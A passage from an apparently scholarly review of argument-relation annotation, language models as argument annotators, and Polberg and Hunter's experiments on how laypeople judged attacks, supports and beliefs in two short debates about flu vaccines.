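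The table is hard to reconcile with the kappas that Stab and Gurevych published. If each annotator marks 18.4 per cent of pairs as support, and a second annotator agrees with 60.5 per cent of those marks, kappa should be about 0.52, well below the reported 0.71. The same calculation for attacks gives about 0.58, against a reported 0.74. Agreement on relations may therefore have been lower than the published kappas suggest.

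Readers agree less often on a whole graph than on a single link. Ralph's case has two attacks, and reinstatement depends on both. If a second reader has an independent 59 per cent chance of finding each attack that the first reader found, the second reader will find both only about a third of the time. Readers should agree more often on the attacks in the experiments, which are more explicit than those in student essays. But an experimenter who took arguments from real text could not assume that most readers would see the intended graph.

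None of these scores measures whether readers take a conflict as one-way or mutual, which mattered so much in the Dubai experiments. Stab and Gurevych required each essay to form a tree, in which every premise has exactly one outgoing link and there are no cycles, so two units could not attack each other. The QT30 guidelines allow an attack only on something a speaker has already said. Annotators who follow these rules will agree on the direction of an attack even if they think, like most of Cramer and Guillaume's students, that an argument and the denial of its premise attack each other.

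### Mistakes and second readings

Researchers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote or discussion, and then publish a single "gold" graph. This makes sense if one annotator made a mistake, but sometimes both have a defensible reading. *Disagreement space in argument analysis* (Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed, 2022) describes a comment Chika Russell made about local elections on *Question Time*. She said that people feel forgotten and let down, and feel "the opportunities are not what they were". One annotator divided this into three units and linked two of them as a reason and a conclusion. The other found two units and treated one as a restatement of the other. The researchers accepted both analyses. A reader will see an argument here if they think people feel let down because they have fewer opportunities, but not if they hear a single complaint in different words.

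One study compared two argument graphs for each of 67 excerpts from QT30 and sorted the 1,402 disagreements between them into three kinds. Errors, which break a rule in the guidelines, made up 65 per cent. Another 20 per cent came from vague language, for example when it was unclear how much of an earlier sentence the word "that" referred to. The remaining 15 per cent were ambiguities, in which the text supports two analyses. In one case, a politician discussing Covid figures ended with the words "So creeping up", and the annotators disagreed about whether he meant cases or deaths.

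Many of these disagreements had nothing to do with attack or support, such as those over punctuation and phrases like "I think" that annotators should have removed. Of the 548 disagreements about relations, 65 per cent were errors, 9 per cent were due to vagueness and 27 per cent were ambiguities, where a second reading was legitimate. Ambiguities are thus more common for relations than for the task as a whole, and 85 per cent of the graphs had at least one.

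The share of errors probably overstates how often annotators misunderstood the text. One senior analyst did the sorting and counted anything that went against the guidelines as an error. Some errors were misreadings, such as treating an evasive reply as an answer. Others broke a convention, such as the rule that attacks must point backwards in the conversation. An annotator who broke that rule may still have understood the exchange.

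### Language models as annotators

Language models can now do the same task, and researchers usually score them by comparing their labels with a gold standard made by people. If the gold standard contains mistakes, a model's correct labels can be counted as errors. For *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers re-examined 46 items about the minimum wage on which GPT-4o or o3-mini, two models from OpenAI, had disagreed with the human annotators. In many of them the annotators were wrong, and in a few both the annotators and the model were wrong. With these corrections, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o was right 91 per cent of the time and o3-mini 87.5 per cent.

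Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but not lower it, because mistakes the model shares with the annotators still count as correct. The researchers thought such shared mistakes were rare, since people and models probably agree on the easier cases, but they did not check this. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), a later study with the same main title, extends the comparison to GPT-5.2 and still describes how far language models can reproduce human annotation of relations as an open question.

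The German short texts allow a rough comparison between models and people. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) tested models on pairs of units from this corpus, with "support", "attack" and "neutral" as the possible labels. GPT-4.1 and a much smaller specialised model reached an F1 score of about 0.8, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. Peldszus and Stede had used the same measure to score their 26 students on whether each unit states the main claim, supports something or attacks something. Most scored between 0.8 and 0.9 after about half an hour with the guidelines.

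These models did about as well as people with very little training, although the two tasks were not identical. The models were also tested on an easier mix of pairs than ordinary text contains. Only 40 per cent were unrelated, compared with about 80 per cent in the persuasive essays and 92 per cent in the German peer reviews. Human annotators disagree mainly about whether a link exists, so a test with fewer unrelated pairs leaves out much of the difficulty.

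Readers can also disagree at the first step, dividing a text into arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two people counted the arguments in 50 legal submissions and reached the same number only once. One of them consistently used a broader idea of what counts as one argument and so found fewer. The paper's first author then chose one of the two counts for each submission as the gold standard. Counts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a correlation of 0.55 with this standard. The researchers call this strong, but it accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation. Consistent over- or undercounting also doesn't affect a correlation, so we can't tell from this figure which annotator's way of dividing the submissions the model's was closer to.

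## How laypeople mapped two debates about flu vaccines

In a 2018 study in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, Polberg and Hunter, at University College London, asked laypeople to read two short debates about flu vaccines and say how each statement related to the earlier ones. Unlike the annotators of essays and television debates, who worked from guidelines that defined an attack, the participants had no such training. They also rated how far they agreed with each statement, so their opinions can be compared with both the graphs they reported and the one the experimenters intended.

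### Two debates in five steps

In each debate, two fictional people take turns, and every statement stays on the screen once it has appeared. Polberg and Hunter took the content from the websites of the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the British National Health Service. The first debate is about hospital staff:

- A: Hospital staff do not need flu shots.
- B: They are exposed to the virus a lot, so it would be good for them to have the shots.
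- C: The virus is only airborne and a mask is enough protection, so vaccination is unnecessary.
- D: The virus also spreads by touch, so a mask is not enough.
- E: The vaccine works by causing flu, and it is unreasonable to make people ill who might have stayed well.
- F: The vaccine does not cause flu, only side effects such as headaches that people mistake for it.

One speaker puts forward A, C and E, and the other answers with B, D and F. A and B appear together at the first step, and each later step adds one statement. The second debate is about children, and most of it concerns mercury:

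- A2: The flu vaccine is not safe for children.
- B2: It has no poisonous components and is safe.
- C2: It contains some mercury compounds.
- D2: Mercury compounds are poisonous, so the vaccine is not safe.
- E2: The child vaccine contains no mercury compounds.
- F2: Only stabilisers, and possibly traces of antibiotics, accompany the virus.
- G2: The vaccine contains a preservative called thimerosal, which is a mercury compound.
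- H2: Children get a nasal spray, and the makers removed thimerosal from it over 15 years ago.

Here the speaker who opposes the vaccine makes statements A2, C2, D2 and G2. The first three steps add two statements each, and the last two add one each.

At every step, participants looked at each pair of statements on the screen and said whether the later one was a good or somewhat good reason for or against the earlier one. They could also answer that the two were unrelated, or somewhat related in a way the participant could not specify. Polberg and Hunter recorded "against" as attack and "for" as support, whatever the strength, and called the result the participant's declared graph. The first debate ends with 15 pairs and the second with 28. Because participants answered again at each step, each gave 35 answers in the first debate or 71 in the second.

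Participants judged only how a later statement related to an earlier one, which followed the flow of the debate and saved work. So when a later statement attacked an earlier one, they could not report that the earlier one also attacked the later one, although the students Cramer and Guillaume tested had often treated conflicts as mutual.

Polberg and Hunter recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them not to look anything up on Google or Wikipedia. Participants had to pass a language exercise, two attention checks and a test of whether they understood what the statements were about. Of 156 entries, 80 passed, 40 for each debate, and these came from 69 people because 11 judged both debates. This screening should have removed most people who clicked at random, but it did not test whether participants understood the question about relations.

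### How many people saw the intended attacks

In the first debate, the intended graph has five attacks: B attacks A, both C and E attack B, D attacks C, and F attacks E. Polberg and Hunter deliberately left out support links and meant the graph as a minimum, so a participant could add any number of other links and still count as having recognised it.

Even by this standard, no more than half of the 40 participants recognised it at any step. Eighteen did so at the first step, 20 at the second and 12 at the last. Seven recognised it at every step, or 12 if "can't say how" also counts in place of an attack.

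Participants had far less trouble seeing that statements were related than saying how. Polberg and Hunter found that most declared graphs contained all the intended links, regardless of whether the participant had labelled them attack, support or "can't say how". For every pair of statements in both debates, fewer than 9 per cent of the answers were "unrelated". But at some steps, as many as 70 per cent of the declared graphs contained at least one link that the participant could not classify.

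Stab and Gurevych's annotators had the opposite difficulty, disagreeing mostly about whether a link existed. The questionnaire may partly explain this difference, because people who have to answer a question about every pair tend to look for a connection. For example, only two of the 40 participants called F and C unrelated, although F is about headaches after vaccination and C is about masks.

### The core sample

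The relation question caused more trouble than Polberg and Hunter expected, so they reported their results both for all 40 participants (the total sample) and for a core sample. The core sample included participants who recognised the intended graph in at least four of the five steps, with "can't say how" accepted in place of an attack. Sixteen people qualified in the first debate and 15 in the second.

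The table shows how the two samples judged some of the links, as percentages of all answers across the steps. "D on B" means how D bears on B.

| Link | Total: against | Total: for | Total: can't say how | Core: against | Core: for | Core: can't say how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on A (intended attack) | 60.5 | 31.5 | 8.0 | 85.0 | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| C on B (intended attack) | 68.8 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 89.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
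| F on E (intended attack) | 52.5 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 81.3 | 0 | 18.8 |
| D on B | 10.0 | 84.2 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 97.9 | 0 |
| F on A | 27.5 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 43.8 |
| F on C | 30.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| F2 on E2 | 11.7 | 75.8 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 88.9 | 8.9 |
| G2 on F2 (intended attack) | 63.8 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| G2 on C2 | 25.0 | 63.8 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 83.3 | 6.7 |

The core sample looks much more orderly, but some of that order necessarily follows from how its members were selected. People who often called an intended attack a support were excluded. At the first step, 18 people said that B supports A. At most one of them can be in the core sample, because its members gave that answer only once in 80 opportunities. Polberg and Hunter attribute the differences between the samples to the way they chose the core. The core sample still shows how people who recognised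 the intended attacks judged the remaining links, such as D on B, but it cannot show how common such people are.

The clearest link in the first debate is D's support for B, which the experimenters had left out. The most disputed links are those from F to A and from F to C. F replies to E and bears on A and C only indirectly. Among all 40 participants, "can't say how" was the most common answer for both of these links.

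Participants could also have a good reason to disagree with the intended graph. G2 was meant to attack F2, because thimerosal is a preservative and F2 allows only stabilisers and antibiotics. Some participants did not distinguish preservatives from stabilisers, so they took thimerosal as an example of what F2 describes. Polberg and Hunter considered this reading justifiable but kept the attack in the intended graph. Dropping it would have added only one person to the core sample.

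### Signs that some people answered a different question

The answers about G2 and C2 are harder to explain. C2 is the claim that the vaccine contains mercury compounds, and G2 names one such compound, yet participants called G2 a reason against C2 in a quarter of the answers.

Polberg and Hunter suspected that the task had confused people, especially at the start. Judging by their percentages, some participants may have answered whether the later statement was a reason for or against vaccination, and ignored the earlier statement. G2, for example, is a reason against vaccinating children. This mistake doesn't change the answer when the earlier statement favours vaccination, because a reason for vaccination is also a reason for that statement, but it reverses the answer when the earlier statement opposes vaccination.

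Unexpected answers should then be more common for links to statements that oppose vaccination, and they are in both debates. An answer is unexpected if it is "for" between statements by opposing speakers or "against" between statements by the same speaker. In the first debate, unexpected answers average 28 per cent for links to the opponent's statements and 11 per cent for links to the supporter's. In the second, the averages are 26 and 13 per cent.

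Other mistakes could produce the same pattern. Most participants in the first debate agreed with B, and some may have marked whatever convinced them as a reason "for". A is also phrased as a denial, which makes "a reason against A" awkward to think about. The 18 people who said that B supports A probably did not all find a supporting argument in B.

Some participants had a coherent interpretation in which B does not attack A. They took A to mean that nobody should force staff to have the shots, and B to mean that the shots would benefit staff. Under this interpretation the two statements are compatible, although B is still no reason to accept A.

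The odd answers became less frequent with practice but did not disappear, which suggests that confusion at the start was not the whole explanation. The share of people who said that B supports A fell from 45 per cent at the first step to an average of 28 per cent at the other four. For B2 and A2, it fell from 35 to 24 per cent.

### How far apart the graphs were

To compare two people's graphs, Polberg and Hunter added up the differences between the two people's answers for each pair of statements. A pair adds 2 if they chose different answers from attack, support and no relation, and 1 if only one of them answered "can't say how".

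At the first step of the first debate, 18 people saw an attack, 18 saw a support and 4 could not say. Each person who saw an attack agreed with 17 of the other 39, differed by 2 from 18 of them and differed by 1 from 4. Their average distance from the others was (18 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 39, or about 1.03. The next table gives the average over all participants at each step, and that average divided by the number of pairs.

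| Step | First debate: pairs | Distance | Distance per pair | Second debate: pairs | Distance | Distance per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 6 | 4.74 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.75 | 0.79 | 15 | 13.07 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.78 | 0.88 | 21 | 17.91 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 15 | 13.40 | 0.89 | 28 | 22.59 | 0.81 |

The graphs differed more as the debates went on, almost entirely because there were more pairs to disagree about. Disagreement per pair stayed at about 0.8 or 0.9 after the first step. This is high, since two people choosing at random among the six answers would differ by about 1.17 per pair on average. In the core sample, disagreement per pair at the last step was 0.48 in the first debate and 0.41 in the second.

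A formal verdict depends on the whole graph, however, so the growing total matters. At each step, Polberg and Hunter identified the graph that the most people had declared, which they called the common graph. It rarely accounted for more than half of participants, and in later steps more and more people had a graph that nobody else shared.

### Where the extra links came from

The common graph at the end of the first debate joins all 15 pairs, although the intended graph has only five attacks. Polberg and Hunter asked whether existing theory could derive the other ten links from those five.

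They began with paths of attacks. One argument indirectly attacks another if the path from the first to the second has an odd number of attacks, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A, so D defends B and indirectly attacks A. In Ralph's case, C defends A, and most participants described C as a reason for A. If defence is read as support, paths of attacks explain six of the ten extra links.

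Bipolar frameworks offer further ways to derive attacks, from combinations of attack and support. In each of the following, the support may be direct or may run through a chain of arguments:

- Supported attack: X supports Y, and Y attacks Z, so X attacks Z.
- Secondary attack: X attacks Y, and Y supports Z, so X attacks Z.
- Mediated attack: X attacks Y, and Z supports Y, so X attacks Z.
- Extended attack: Y supports X, and Y attacks Z, so X attacks Z.

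Which of these attacks make sense depends on what support means. In *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Prakken explains that the deductive reading of support goes with supported and mediated attacks, and the necessary reading with secondary and extended attacks. The lamp that cannot light without its meter illustrates a secondary attack. A mediated attack works in the other direction. If accepting Z commits a person to Y, whatever defeats Y also counts against Z.

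Polberg and Hunter interpreted defence as support, then added these attacks to the intended graph. The table shows what happened to the ten extra links.

| Extra links in the common graph | From paths of attacks | From bipolar frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| C for A, D for B, E for A, F for B | recovered as defence | recovered as defence |
| D against A, F against A | recovered as indirect attack | recovered as supported or secondary attack |
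| E against D, F against C | not recovered | recovered as mediated attack |
| E for C, F for D | not recovered | recovered only in a second round |

E attacks B, and D supports B, so E has a mediated attack on D. F's attack on C takes another step, because F attacks A only through its support for B. The last two supports appear when one looks for defence again in the enlarged graph. E now attacks D, which attacks C, so E defends C. F attacks E, which now attacks D, so F defends D. A more natural explanation is that people call two statements mutually helpful when both serve the same goal, as E and C do in defending A. Polberg and Hunter knew of no work that had developed this idea for graphs of attacks.

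The second debate was harder to account for, because neither paths of attacks nor supported and secondary attacks could recover eight of its links, all involving C2 or F2. When these two statements are introduced, they have no links in the intended graph. C2 is a fact about mercury and counts against B2 only together with D2, the statement that mercury is poisonous. F2 further supports E2.

Polberg and Hunter therefore considered adding two supports by hand, from D2 to C2 and from F2 to E2. Three of the missing attacks then follow. Since D2 supports C2 and attacks B2, C2 has an extended attack on B2. Since F2 supports E2, which attacks C2 and D2, F2 has supported attacks on both. The remaining three links (C2 supporting A2, F2 supporting B2 and F2 attacking A2) again need a second round.

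This success is less impressive than it may seem, because the theory leaves open which indirect attacks to use, and researchers have not agreed on them. *Collective Argumentation* (2021) builds its notion of conflict from supported and secondary attacks, while *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (2023) lets direct or mediated attacks defend an argument. Polberg and Hunter looked for whichever notions would reproduce the answers, without committing to a reading of support in advance. They also knew of no study on whether people connect a given type of support with the indirect attacks that theory assigns to it.

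The results fit just as well with a much simpler rule, under which participants marked two statements as supporting if the same speaker made them and as attacking otherwise. This rule reproduces all 15 links of the common graph at the end of the first debate and all 28 at the end of the second, including those that the formal notions reach only in a second round. The speakers never concede a point or contradict themselves, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who traced paths through a graph from people who kept track of sides. Ordinary debates like those on *Question Time* could, because speakers there often attack their own statements, and this rule would mark those attacks as support.

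The distinction affects which arguments a semantics accepts. At the fourth step of the first debate, someone has just claimed that the vaccine causes flu (E), and nobody has answered. In the intended graph, E defeats B, so A is in. D is also in, because nothing attacks it, and C is out. In the common graph, E also attacks D, so D is out, and C is in because its only attacker is out. Grounded semantics then accepts that the virus is only airborne and a mask is enough, only because someone said that the vaccine causes flu. At the last step, F defeats E, and the labels are the same in both graphs again. A person who calls E a reason against D may mean only that it helps the other side, which doesn't justify rejecting D.

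### Giving probabilities to graphs

When a program argues with a new person, it is uncertain which attacks that person will see. The constellation approach represents this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to whole graphs. It starts from a full graph and gives a probability $P(G)$ to each subgraph $G$, which may leave out some arguments or attacks. These probabilities add up to 1. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) gives the usual interpretation, that one of the subgraphs is the "true" one. Polberg and Hunter interpret the true graph as the one that a particular person has in mind.

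The probability that grounded semantics accepts an argument $a$ is the total probability of the graphs in which it does so. If $gr(G)$ is the grounded extension of $G$, then

$$P_{gr}(a) = \sum_{G \,:\, a \in gr(G)} P(G).$$

Polberg and Hunter point out that the shares of participants who declared each graph form such a distribution. The first step of the first debate has only two statements, so one can do the calculation by hand.

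| How participants saw B's bearing on A | Participants | Probability | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 18 | 0.45 | out | in |
| Support | 18 | 0.45 | in | in |
| Can't say how | 4 | 0.10 | in | in |

B has no attacker in any of these graphs, so grounded semantics accepts it with probability 1. It accepts A unless B attacks it, which gives

$$P_{gr}(A) = \frac{18 + 4}{40} = \frac{22}{40} = 0.55.$$

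Dung's semantics ignores support, so the people who saw a support and those who could not say what the link was both have a graph without attacks. Polberg and Hunter suggest treating unclear links differently, by giving some probability to a graph where the link is an attack and some to a graph where it is a support. If the four unclear answers are split evenly, the probability of A falls to 0.5, and if all four count as attacks, it falls to 0.45.

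The result is much more sensitive to mistakes about the question. If the 18 people who reported a support had seen an attack, the probability of A would be 4/40, or 0.1. It also matters that the questions asked about only one direction. If the 18 who reported an attack thought that A and B attack each other, grounded semantics would accept neither statement in their graph, so the probability of A would still be 0.55, but that of B would fall from 1 to 0.55.

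The figure of 0.55 is the probability of meeting a person whose graph makes A acceptable. It is not a degree of belief in A, and most participants disagreed with A throughout.

Some versions of the approach simplify the calculation by giving each argument its own probability and treating these as independent, an assumption that *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* makes explicit. The same shortcut for attacks would go badly wrong here. Multiplying the shares of answers that recognised each of the five intended attacks in the first debate gives

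$$0.605 \times 0.688 \times 0.667 \times 0.538 \times 0.525 \approx 0.08,$$

so only about 8 per cent of people should have recognised all five at the last step. In fact, 30 per cent did. (The first four shares are averages over several steps, so the 8 per cent is approximate.) People who read one link as intended tended to read the others as intended too.

A distribution over whole graphs avoids this error, and *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) defines the constellation approach in this general form. But such a distribution is hard to estimate. Four possible labels for each of 15 pairs give $4^{15}$ possible graphs, more than a billion, and 40 people can supply at most 40 of them.

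Polberg and Hunter conclude that their data support the constellation approach. The data show that something like it is needed, because any single graph would misrepresent a large share of the participants, even at the first step. But Polberg and Hunter did not use the approach to calculate which statements people would accept, so the study does not test how well it predicts people's opinions.

### Whether people need support as a separate relation

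Polberg and Hunter also conclude that the data favour bipolar frameworks over frameworks with attacks alone. The presence of supports in the declared graphs is weak evidence for this. The experimenters had put no supports into the intended graph, so any support participants reported counted as an addition. The questionnaire also offered "reason for", in two strengths, as an answer for every pair, so participants did not have to come up with the idea of support themselves.

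The stronger argument is that defence cannot account for all the supports. In the first debate, it accounts for all except E's support for C and F's support for D, which the simple rule about sides also explains. The link between D and B, which participants judged most consistently, is a clear case of defence.

The second debate has better examples. When F2 and E2 appear together at the third step, nothing attacks E2, so F2 cannot be defending it. Participants still called F2 a reason for E2 in 76 per cent of answers over the last three steps, and in 89 per cent in the core sample. But both statements favour the vaccine, so a participant who judged F2 as a reason for vaccination, rather than for E2, would have given the same answer.

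D2 and C2 avoid this problem. Both oppose the vaccine, so a participant who made that mistake would have answered "against". Nothing attacks C2 when D2 appears, so again D2 cannot be defending it. For this pair, 52 per cent of the answers were "for", 28 per cent "against" and 16 per cent "can't say how". This is probably the study's best evidence that people see support where there is no defence, though only a narrow majority of the answers show it.

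It is less clear that the support is between two separate arguments. The fact that mercury is poisonous is no reason to think that the vaccine contains any. C2 and D2 are joint premises for the conclusion that the vaccine is unsafe, so participants who linked them may have been recognising two parts of a single argument. The questionnaire had no way to record this, and Prakken objects that the experiment therefore cannot show whether support belongs between arguments or inside them.

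## How strongly readers of the flu debates agreed with each statement

At every step of the two flu debates, participants also said how far they agreed with each statement on the screen, and explained why. They could choose one of seven levels or "don't know". Polberg and Hunter turned the levels into numbers:

| Strongly disagree | Disagree | Somewhat disagree | Neither | Somewhat agree | Agree | Strongly agree |
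|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |

They counted "don't know" as 3/6, the same as "neither".

These numbers follow the epistemic approach, in which the graph is fixed and each argument has a probability that represents one person's belief in it. In *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, Hunter and Thimm (2014) interpret this probability as the degree of belief that the argument's premises are valid and that its claim follows from them. A person believes an argument if its probability is above 0.5, disbelieves it if below 0.5, and does neither at exactly 0.5.

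Formally, the approach assigns a probability $P(E)$ to every set $E$ of arguments that a person might believe together. These probabilities add up to 1, and the belief in a single argument is the total for the sets that contain it:

$$P(a) = \sum_{E \,:\, a \in E} P(E).$$

Suppose a reader assigns probability 0.7 to the set containing only B, 0.2 to the set containing both A and B, and 0.1 to the empty set. Then $P(B) = 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$ and $P(A) = 0.2$. The rules that Polberg and Hunter tested use only the probabilities of single arguments, so they did not need to ask readers about sets.

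### Splitting a semantics into smaller rules

Nothing so far prevents a person from fully believing two arguments that attack each other. The epistemic approach therefore adds postulates, rules that each restrict belief in one respect. Of the seven in the table, the first five apply to every attack by an argument $b$ on an argument $a$, and the last two apply to every argument $a$. The last column shows the results for a reader who believes an attacker at 4/6 and its target at 5/6, in a graph with only these two arguments and that one attack.

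| Postulate | In symbols | In words | 4/6 and 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential | if $P(b) > 0.5$ and $P(a) > 0.5$, then $P(b) < P(a)$ | Anyone who believes both must believe the target more | met |
| Rational | if $P(b) > 0.5$, then $P(a) \leq 0.5$ | Anyone who believes the attacker does not believe the target | broken |
| Strict | if $P(b) > 0.5$, then $P(a) < 0.5$ | Anyone who believes the attacker disbelieves the target | broken |
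| Protective | if $P(a) > 0.5$, then $P(b) < 0.5$ | Anyone who believes the target disbelieves the attacker | broken |
| Coherent | $P(a) \leq 1 - P(b)$ | The more one believes the attacker, the less one may believe the target | broken |
| Discharging | if $P(a) < 0.5$, then some attacker $b$ has $P(b) > 0.5$ | Disbelief needs a believed attacker | met |
| Trusting | if every attacker $b$ has $P(b) < 0.5$, then $P(a) > 0.5$ | Without a credible attacker, one must believe the argument | met |

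This reader meets the preferential postulate because 4/6 is less than 5/6. She violates the rational postulate because she believes both arguments, and the coherent postulate because 5/6 is greater than 1 − 4/6 = 2/6. She meets the discharging postulate because she disbelieves neither argument, and the trusting postulate because she believes the attacker, which has no attackers of its own.

Some participants held beliefs like this at the first step of the debate about hospital staff. One thought that doctors and nurses seem less prone to the diseases they treat, which favours A (staff do not need flu shots), but also that extra precautions could not hurt in a bad flu season, which favours B (the shots would be good for them). This position is reasonable, but of the five postulates about an attacker and its target, only the preferential one allows it.

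*Explainable Automated Reasoning in Law using Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2020) describes coherence as an upper limit on belief in an argument, set by belief in its attackers. On the seven-point scale, a coherent reader disagrees with an argument at least as strongly as they agree with its attacker. If B attacks A, a reader who strongly agrees with B and somewhat disagrees with A is strict and protective, but not coherent.

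Four of the postulates together reproduce complete semantics. Caminada's rules for the labels "in" and "out" each make two claims, and each claim is one postulate if one reads belief as "in" and disbelief as "out":

- If an argument is in, all its attackers are out (protective).
- If all its attackers are out, it is in (trusting).
- If an argument is out, some attacker is in (discharging).
- If some attacker is in, it is out (strict).

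The protective and discharging postulates alone give the labelling version of admissible semantics. When a person's opinions do not fit complete semantics, the postulates can show which part they violate.

All this depends on treating 0.5 as the border between belief and disbelief. *smProbLog* (2023) presents an objection based on a system that computes beliefs from a person's initial leanings and all the relations in the graph. In the resulting distribution, a probability above 0.5 has no special meaning, so beliefs can fit the graph as a whole and still break some of the postulates.

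### Which rules people followed

Polberg and Hunter calculated the share of the five steps at which each participant's ratings satisfied a postulate, then averaged these shares across participants. They did this for the intended graph, each participant's declared graph and the common graph, using only the attacks.

In the first debate, participants adhered well to the postulates about conflict between two arguments, whichever graph the researchers used. Adherence fell as the postulates became more demanding, from preferential to rational to strict, and was lower again for coherence. It was also lower for the discharging and trusting postulates, where it varied much more with the choice of graph. Adherence to the postulates about conflict was higher in the core sample, whose members had mostly recognised the intended attacks.

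In the second debate, about children and mercury, adherence again fell as the postulates became more demanding. More people were undecided than in the first debate, probably because the statements were more technical and participants could not look anything up. This lowered adherence to the strict and protective postulates, which a person breaks by staying neutral about one argument while believing the other. On the declared graphs, adherence rose for the rational postulate, which lets a person be neutral about either argument, and for the discharging postulate, which requires a believed attacker only for arguments the person disbelieves. The core sample scored much like the full sample on the postulates about conflict and better on the discharging and trusting ones.

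Polberg and Hunter published these rates as bar charts, but they describe the rate for the rational postulate as similar to the 78 per cent of speakers in Rosenfeld and Kraus's study who avoided conflicting arguments. Random answers provide a baseline for this figure. A person breaks the rational postulate only by agreeing with both an attacker and its target. Someone who picks levels at random would do this for a single attack with probability 3/7 × 3/7, or 18 per cent, and so comply 82 per cent of the time. On the intended graph of the first debate, which grows to five attacks, random answers would comply at about 63 per cent of steps on average. A participant who answered "neither" to every statement would comply at every step.

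The published opinions imply that between five and nine of the 40 participants agreed with both A and B at the first step of that debate. Random answers would have produced about seven. The participants were clearly not answering at random, since nearly all agreed with B and most disagreed with A, but their compliance at that step is weak evidence of how they handle conflict.

### Reasons missing from the graph

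The first debate also shows how people can respect conflicts between pairs and still depart from Dung's semantics. In the intended graph, each new statement reverses the labels of A and B:

| Step | New statement | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | out | in |
| 2 | C: a mask is enough protection | in | out |
| 3 | D: the virus also spreads by touch | out | in |
| 4 | E: the vaccine works by causing flu | in | out |
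| 5 | F: the vaccine does not cause flu | out | in |

These labels are the same under grounded, preferred and complete semantics. But 36 of the 40 participants agreed with B at all five steps, so at most four could have matched B's formal label at step 2 or step 4.

A reader who still agreed with B at step 2 could also agree with C, which breaks the rational, strict and protective postulates. Or she could disagree with C, which is consistent with the conflict between B and C but breaks the discharging and trusting postulates, because nothing in the graph attacks C yet. If she already knew that flu spreads by touch, disagreeing was sensible because she was using D, which nobody had stated yet.

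Polberg and Hunter tried to capture such knowledge by adding an argument to each declared graph, drawn from the reasons participants gave for their ratings. For example, a person who disbelieves F might explain that everyone she knows gets very sick after the shot. Her explanation becomes the missing attacker of F, so her disbelief no longer violates the discharging postulate.

Adding these reasons significantly changed adherence to the discharging and trusting postulates in both debates (p = .002 for each in the first and p < .001 for each in the second), but not to the preferential, rational, strict and protective postulates. An extra argument can justify disbelief that looked groundless, but not belief in two arguments that attack each other. Polberg and Hunter suggest that if a user respects conflicts but seems to disbelieve things for no reason, a persuasion program should ask what else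 the user knows.

However, the improvement is weak evidence for the theory because it is almost automatic. Any disbelief satisfies the discharging postulate once researchers add an attacker that the person believes. If they may also assume reasons that the person never gave, no set of ratings could count against the postulate. Eight participants in the first debate and five in the second did leave out their reasons, explaining only that a statement new to them was true or false.

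Another likely cause is that some participants misunderstood the question about relations. In the first debate, ratings fitted the discharging and trusting postulates better on the intended graph than on the graphs participants had declared themselves (p < .001 for each). Hidden knowledge does not explain this difference, because neither kind of graph includes it. Thirty people disagreed with A throughout, but only 18 said at the first step that B attacks it. So at least twelve disagreed with A without reporting anything against it, although B was visible and nearly everyone agreed with B. In the core sample, the intended and declared graphs gave similar results, but adding participants' own reasons still made a difference. Both causes probably affected the full sample.

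### Whether three labels are enough

Polberg and Hunter conclude that three labels are too few to describe people's opinions. Most participants used at least four of the seven levels during a debate, and few limited themselves to the two extremes and the midpoint. In the first debate, participants most often used four or six levels in the full sample, and four or five in the core sample. In the second, using five levels was more common than using four in the full sample, and equally common in the core sample.

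The researchers showed that this pattern did not come from random clicking. Someone who chose at random for the 20 ratings in the first debate would use all seven levels about 70 per cent of the time, and exactly four about once in 2,000 times.

But a defender of Dung would say that readers accept, reject or remain undecided, and then have to express this on a scale with no option called "accept". A reader who only accepts or rejects still has three levels of agreement and three of disagreement to choose from. One who wavers between "agree" and "strongly agree", and between "disagree" and "strongly disagree", uses four levels, one of the most common numbers in the experiment. A reader who accepts ten statements and rejects ten, picking one of the three suitable levels at random each time, will use all six levels about 90 per cent of the time.

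Combining all five steps in the count makes this more likely, because a person who first agrees with B and later strongly agrees with it has used two levels for one statement. Many participants in the second debate were neutral, which counts against a model with only two labels, but a third label, "undecided", already covers them.

To show that the levels express real degrees of belief, an experiment would have to link them to something else. For instance, it could test whether people give a statement the same level when asked again, or whether the level predicts if they go on to have the vaccine. Rahwan and colleagues had somewhat better evidence of this kind in Dubai, where average confidence changed with the arguments and only partly recovered.

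### Strong beliefs and strong reasons

Some formal models give an attack the same status as the argument it comes from. The questions about relations partly test whether people think this way, because participants could call a statement a "good reason" or only a "somewhat good reason" for or against another. If they do, they should rate statements they firmly believe as good reasons and statements they doubt as weaker ones. The links they cannot classify should come from statements they are undecided about.

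Polberg and Hunter grouped the ratings by strength, so that "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" both count as strong opinions. The two debates gave different results:

| Opinion of the statement | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | mostly good reasons | mostly good reasons |
| Moderate ("agree" or "disagree") | good and somewhat good reasons about equally | good reasons in at least half of cases |
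| Weak ("somewhat") | mostly somewhat good reasons | good and somewhat good reasons about equally |
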